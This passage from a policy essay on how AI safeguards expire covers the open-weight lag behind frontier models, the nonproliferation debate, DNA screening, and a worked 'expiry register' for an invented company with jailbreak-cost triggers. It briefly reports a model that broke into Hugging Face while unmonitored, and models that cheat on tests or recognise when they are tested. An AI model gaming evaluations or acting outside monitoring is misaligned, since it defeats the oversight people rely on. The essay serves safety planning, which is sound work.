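| 60 to 90 days for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect isn't larger because researchers keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All six figures depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent estimates. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

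Delaying frontier development can shorten the adaptation buffer. Mythos Preview gave defenders 143 days' warning of GLM-5.3. If Anthropic had finished Mythos six weeks later and Z.ai had kept to its schedule, defenders would have had 101 days. The buffer keeps its length only if the delay also slows open developers, for example because they distil the leader's models or copy its methods. Planners who want time to adapt should therefore prefer delays that come after testers have seen the capability, such as withholding weights, to delays that postpone testing.

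The figure of two to three days also leaves out the security work Anthropic wanted the six weeks for. If someone steals a restricted model's weights, the restriction ends immediately. Suppose the hazard of theft is 0.1 a year and Anthropic keeps the model restricted for seven months. The chance of theft in that time is about 5.7%. If six weeks of security work halves the hazard, the chance drops to 2.9%. That reduction could easily be worth more than three days, although nobody outside the company can check the hazard or how much the work would lower it.

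### The dispute over nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have tried for decades to keep away from terrorists. Toner summarises their programme as compute security (tracking where advanced chips go), information security (protecting model weights) and technical safeguards (stopping models from helping with attacks).

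Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them. She objects to trying to prevent access indefinitely, because enforcement would become more invasive and less effective as the capability got cheaper. She supports keeping new capabilities private for a few months or years. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want about the same thing. These advocates are often at least as worried, she finds, about AI systems escaping human control as about people misusing them.

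In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extraordinary controls would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure, since one leaked model could defeat the controls. A model often can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they would put more of the defence where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. On hacking, an article in Lawfare similarly argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

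In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restricting AI models does active harm. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can test their own software before release. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI helps them less than it helps defenders. Attackers also have good reason to avoid hosted models, where they may be monitored. Restricting those models would therefore mostly deprive defenders. Saxe wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, and wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, so that the world's servers don't come to depend on Chinese models.

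In a July essay, Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling", almost three months before Anthropic announced that open models had caught up. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about what criminal groups could do with a capable model on their own machines, where no company can see or stop them. The two essays are compatible. If models that criminals run themselves are the main danger, restricting access to a model that a company can monitor achieves less.

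The argument is weakest for the first weeks after a breakthrough. In April no open model could do what Mythos Preview did, and public access would have given attackers the ability on the same day as defenders. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in one product, whereas defenders have to fix every flaw and distribute the fixes. A head start of a few months for maintainers of the most important software seems worth having, even if other defenders have to wait.

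Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has changed his position slightly. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he thought it was too early to treat Mythos as a reason to stop progress in open models, but wondered how much software people could fix during months of private access and what would never be fixed. Early in the autumn he went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos as open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed.

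After the October disclosures, Lambert mostly stood by that judgement, though nervously. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word, because he expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing, and by October 30 he had seen only the first.

The outcome so far is evidence against the most alarming predictions about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't test the April decision very well. By the time the open model came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to fix software flaws. All of those flaws would still have been present if the release had happened in April.

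The evidence from hacking also doesn't apply to biology. PHP's developers could ship a repair the day after a leak, and people could learn from many failed or minor attacks. Nobody can patch the human immune system that quickly, and a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen might kill millions. Wide access also helps biological defenders less, because their slowest steps are laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, and debates about nonproliferation should treat the two separately.

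### Protections that do not depend on the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues sort protections by where they interrupt the path from an AI model to harm. Some avoid harmful use, for example by making criminals expect punishment. Others defend against it, so that the attempt fails, or remedy the damage afterwards. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, working out responses and putting them into practice. None of these protections expires when an equally capable open-weight model appears, though a more capable model can still weaken them.

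Faster patching is the defence with the shortest lead time. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to public releases more quickly, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy may not work for long, because models are getting better at reconstructing code from finished programs. Saxe lists even more basic steps: removing control pages from the public internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and replacing software with known flaws. The first step would have protected owners from the October attacks on exposed Palo Alto Networks equipment, whichever model the attackers used.

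Screening DNA orders is the equivalent in biology. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone with perfect instructions from an AI model still has to obtain the DNA. The main weakness is that a customer can go to a company that doesn't screen.

American rules have not closed that gap. Under President Biden's AI executive order, the White House issued a framework in 2024 that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The framework never covered purchases made without federal money, and much of the screening has therefore been voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory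 in the EU.

Screening needs maintenance too. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The repair took around ten months, which is longer than the current open-weight lag, so screeners should start testing against new biological models well before anyone can download them.

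Early detection limits outbreaks that screening fails to prevent. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. Monitoring sewage and testing patients for unfamiliar pathogens can provide that warning, but both need laboratories and staff in place beforehand. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, which works against a new pathogen before anyone has identified it, and investing in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

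A vaccine takes longer. Regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days.

| Protection | Stage | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser updates | Defend | About a week between releases |
| Patching in large organisations | Defend | Weeks or months |
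| Updating DNA screening software | Defend | About 10 months in the one published case |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | Remedy | 326 days for Covid-19; the target is 100 |

Even 100 days would use up most of the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and those 100 days don't include making and distributing billions of doses. But the factories, trial networks and stockpiles would also help against a natural pandemic, so a government can justify starting on them without first settling when a dangerous open-weight model will arrive.

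## Setting triggers and owners, and how expiry plans fail

Safeguards can take months or years to replace, so a developer needs to know when to start, what would bring that date forward and who has to act. An expiry register is a table that records this information for each safeguard.

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proposes "debt cards", which are similar to an expiry register. Developers would use them to record gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The paper calls the cost of closing these gaps AI safety debt, after technical debt, programmers' term for the extra work that quick fixes cause later. It argues that safety debt is harder to manage, partly because closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem and partly because the harm falls largely on people outside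 the company. An expiry register also includes safeguards that still work, so that developers can plan for a gap before it opens.

### A worked register

Fernhill is an invented company with a hosted model, an open-weight model and an image generator. The attacker budgets of $10,000 and $1,000 come from RAND. The other inputs are invented and labelled as such, and the dates are calculated from them, counting from December 1, 2026.

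| Field | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Image generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard | Classifier for requests about biological weapons | Filter that kept dangerous biology out of the training data | Hidden watermark |
| Assumption | A lone professional with $10,000 can't find a universal jailbreak | A lone professional with $10,000 can't get the data and expert help to retrain the model | An amateur with $1,000 can't get a working watermark remover |
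| Latest measured cost | $60,000 (invented) | $80,000 (invented) | $4,000 (invented) |
| Expiry range | March 2028 to July 2029 | June 2027 to February 2029 | October 2027 to December 2028 |
| Lead time | 9 months (invented) | 18 months (invented) | 12 months (invented) |
| Start date | June 2027 to October 2028 | December 2023 to August 2025 | April 2026 to June 2027 |
| Trigger, if it comes before the start date | Measured cost of $40,000 or less | Somebody publishes a suitable dataset | Somebody publishes a tool that removes the mark |
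| Successor | Verified access for detailed biology questions | Filtering with suppression during training | Matching images against the company's logs |
| Owner | Head of safeguards | Head of model releases | Head of media products |

For the hosted model, Fernhill expects the attack cost after repairs to fall by a factor of 2 to 4 each year (an invented range). The expiry formula gives 1.3 years at the fast rate, from ln(60,000/10,000) ÷ ln(4), and 2.6 years at the slow rate. Subtracting the nine-month lead time gives the start dates.

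Most of the cost of removing the watermark is skilled work, which Fernhill expects to get 2 to 5 times cheaper each year (invented). The cost of that work would fall fourfold in ln(4) ÷ ln(5), or 0.86 years, at the fast rate and in 2 years at the slow one. Each mark must also stay readable for six months after someone generates the image (invented), so the start date is 18 months before expiry.

The open-weight filter needs a different calculation because the data barrier would disappear suddenly. Fernhill puts the hazard at 0.1 to 0.4 a year (invented) and treats the safeguard as expired when its chance of still working drops to 80%. The chance drops that far in −ln(0.8)/0.1, or 2.2 years, at the lower hazard and in about seven months at the higher one. The filter has to protect each released model for two years (invented), and a better filter takes 18 months to build, so Fernhill should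 have started building it 3.5 years before expiry.

Both of those start dates have passed. Fernhill should stop releasing models that depend on this filter until it has something better. Copies already in circulation still need two years of protection, and their chance of getting it is 82% at the lower hazard and 45% at the higher one.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | False alarm | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
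| Calendar date | Work starts although the attack hasn't become cheaper | Somebody finds a sudden break before the date |
| Measured attack cost | Testers get lucky or use easier questions | Attackers use a method that testers never tried |
| Capability of a rival or open-weight model | The model does well on public tests but can't do the dangerous task | No test covers the task, or nobody tests the model |
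| Incident | The attacker would have succeeded without the AI model | Nobody detects the misuse or connects it to the model |

Every entry should have a calendar date, because it works even if nobody has measured anything. A measured cost is closer to what the developer cares about, but the trigger has to be well above the attacker budget to leave time for the replacement. If the lead time is *Y* years and testers measure the cost every *m* years, the trigger should be at least

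*B* × *f*^(*Y* + *m*)

With quarterly tests (invented) and the fast rate, Fernhill's trigger for the hosted model is $10,000 × 4^(0.75 + 0.25), or $40,000.

A single measurement can be badly wrong. Suppose the true average cost of a jailbreak is still $60,000, testers spend an illustrative $40,000 each quarter, and one success sets off the trigger. If successes come at random, about 49% of quarters will have a false alarm. If the true cost has dropped to $20,000, the testers will miss the change 14% of the time. Spending $120,000 and requiring three successes would reduce false alarms to 32% and misses to 6%.

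Waiting for alarms in two consecutive quarters would cost less and cut false alarms to 24%, but it would raise misses to 25%. A better plan is to start the inexpensive work, such as design and hiring, after one alarm and commit the rest of the money after a second.

A trigger based on other companies' models needs a test of the specific danger it covers. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, so an index of general ability could set off a hacking trigger months too early.

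OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how capability and incident triggers can complement each other. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached "Critical" hacking ability, a danger level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Because OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the danger, it had 25 more days than if it had waited for confirmation.

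Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. A capability trigger can't work if a company underestimates its model. OpenAI had underestimated this one, and it took the breach to expose the mistake. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning on its most capable models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

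### Overlap and shared weaknesses

A new safeguard usually has weaknesses that its developers didn't find in testing, so they should keep the old one running until the new one has faced real attackers for a while. Running both takes some computing time and may annoy users by refusing more ordinary requests. If each of two filters refuses a different 0.05% of ordinary traffic, together they refuse 0.1%.

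The developer can check whether the two safeguards fail against different attacks by testing both against the same set of attacks. As an invented example, suppose the old filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the new one misses 20. If the misses were independent, about two attacks would get past both. If 15 get past both, the filters share a weakness, and keeping the old one stops only five attacks that the new one would have missed.

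This test covers only known attacks, so the developer should also compare the assumptions behind the safeguards. Fernhill's open-weight filter and its planned successor both depend on attackers lacking the right data. Suppression slows retraining, but a large enough published dataset could defeat both safeguards. Fernhill needs a different fallback for its most dangerous models, such as keeping their weights private.

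The other two successors are better choices. Matching against logs doesn't rely on the hidden watermark. Verified access depends on identity checks, which a new jailbreak doesn't defeat, though a stolen account might.

### Ranking entries by reversibility

When several safeguards are due for replacement at once, a developer should first replace those whose failure it couldn't undo. Barnett lists 15 ways that governments could lose the option to restrain AI development and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

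| Rating | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better training methods; developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Losing track of existing AI chips; training spread across many small clusters; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections |

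Developing a dangerous model gets the worst rating even if nobody releases it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

By this standard, Fernhill's open-weight model comes first. Its hosted model comes second, because the company can repair the classifier but can't take back weapons instructions that someone has already obtained. The image generator comes last even though its start date may already have passed, because a missing label usually does less harm. If Fernhill has enough staff for all three, it shouldn't delay any of them.

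Treaties built on compute limits would need an entry too. Barnett describes one that bans training above a set amount of compute, moves large groups of chips into monitored data centres and lets countries check one another. The treaty assumes that models trained below the limit aren't dangerous and that training a dangerous one takes a cluster large enough to monitor. Governments can lower the limit after researchers find a better training method, but they can't undo the discovery.

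Suppose, for illustration, that negotiating a change to the limit takes two years. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit has to start at one-ninth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it has to start at 1/3,600 of that compute. A limit that low would probably ban many harmless models, which helps explain why the proposed treaty also restricts research into better methods.

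Barnett finds no clear "points of no return" and therefore recommends acting early. Some dispute the aim of preserving governments' option to restrain AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extraordinary controls would concentrate power in a few companies, and Saxe thinks that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Preserving the option also has drawbacks now, such as limits on selling chips to small buyers. Barnett accepts that the measures are less useful to governments that will settle for less certainty about safety. But the ratings are useful even to someone who opposes any such treaty, because nobody can recall released weights.

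### What company frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety frameworks. The table compares the review rules in documents from three of these companies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Regular review | Condition for an earlier review or report |
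| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | It releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | A framework assessment at least every 12 months, and a decision every 6 months on updating reports about its most capable models | It has reason to think that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds |
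| Google | A framework review at least once a year | It has reason to think that the framework, or its own compliance, is no longer adequate |

None of these documents sets an expiry date for an individual safeguard, or an attack cost at which the company must replace one. OpenAI comes closest, because it has to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might stop being valid. A measured attack cost would be a good condition to record. But OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and a jailbreak can become much cheaper while the model stays the same. The condition in the last column could cover this case, provided somebody is measuring the cost.

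Google sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level, and may test more often if models improve too quickly for those thresholds to give enough warning. But it can count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept the risk of its own model. That makes sense for one company, but if every company does it, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

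### Stale measurements and overstretched testers

If an attack gets four times cheaper each year, a six-month-old measurement is twice the current cost. Fernhill's $60,000 attack would now cost $30,000, already below its trigger. An early sign of this problem is a cost figure older than the testing interval or from a previous version of the model.

Testing schedules tend to slip. In its policy's revision history, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it finished one round of model evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A longer interval may be worth it for better tests, but it requires a higher trigger. If Fernhill switched from quarterly to six-monthly tests, its trigger would rise from $40,000 to about $57,000, just below the current cost.

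Outside testers may lack the time or computing power to do better. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested.

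Good tests are getting more expensive too. EquiStamp, a testing company, considered building a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million to build, before the cost of running it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traces many of these problems to companies giving testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A contract could guarantee a minimum testing time and number of queries before the developer knows the result. A falling number of attempts per test is an early sign of trouble, because fewer failed attacks support a weaker claim about the safeguard.

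### Reviews that oblige nobody to act

A review can find a problem without anyone having to fix it. Anthropic names a responsible scaling officer and commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic could pass by publishing a report on time, even if the report showed that one of its safeguards was about to fail. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that framework's governance section thin and says it relies on internal judgement.

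A reorganisation can also remove an owner. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's governance framework lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose updates, so if that post were empty, there would be one fewer way to raise a problem.

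A register should therefore specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. Fernhill could, for example, automatically stop releasing weights when an owner misses a start date. Early signs of this failure are a vacant post or a start date that the owner has postponed twice without new measurements.

### Pressure to relax a limit

Limits are easiest to support when they don't restrict anyone. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for its next safety level before it developed models at the current level, which worked somewhat like a start date. It dropped the promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels.

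In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated its own plans from recommendations for the industry, which it wouldn't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The employee who led the rewrite explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but accepts that it had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

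Looser rules don't always lead to less caution. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no rule required it to. OpenAI also rewrote its framework just as a model reached a limit, but it was adding monitoring at the time. Still, when a company changes a limit that is about to stop a release, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is an honest correction or a convenient one.

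A warning sign is a proposal to loosen a limit when a model is close to crossing it. The register could let a company tighten a limit immediately, but require a six-month wait to loosen one and approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the model's release.

### Replacements without money

Anthropic describes the public goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met a goal to launch several ambitious research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. This was sensible because launching a project doesn't mean that a safeguard will be ready when the old one expires. If a replacement safeguard's only milestones are announcements, and it has no staff, budget or test date, its start date has probably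 passed without any real work.

The plan should also budget for running costs. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. If Fernhill spends a hypothetical $50 million on the training it needs to monitor, a similar system would add about $10 million. Fernhill has a financial reason to delay this spending, since most of the harm from a failed safeguard would fall on outsiders, so it should set the money aside before the trigger requires it.

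### What to publish

A public register lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping to its plan, but it also shows attackers which safeguards are weakest and how long they may have to wait. For its hosted model, Fernhill could publish the owner, the date of the last test and whether the start date has passed. It could give the measured cost and the cheapest attack only to outside reviewers and government testers.

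Anthropic already does something similar with its risk reports. It discloses that it has removed material from the public version and shares the full report with at least 200 employees. Secrecy is much less useful for an open-weight model, because attackers can run the same tests on their own copies. Fernhill should publish that entry's measured cost and expiry range, so that defenders know how little time they may have.
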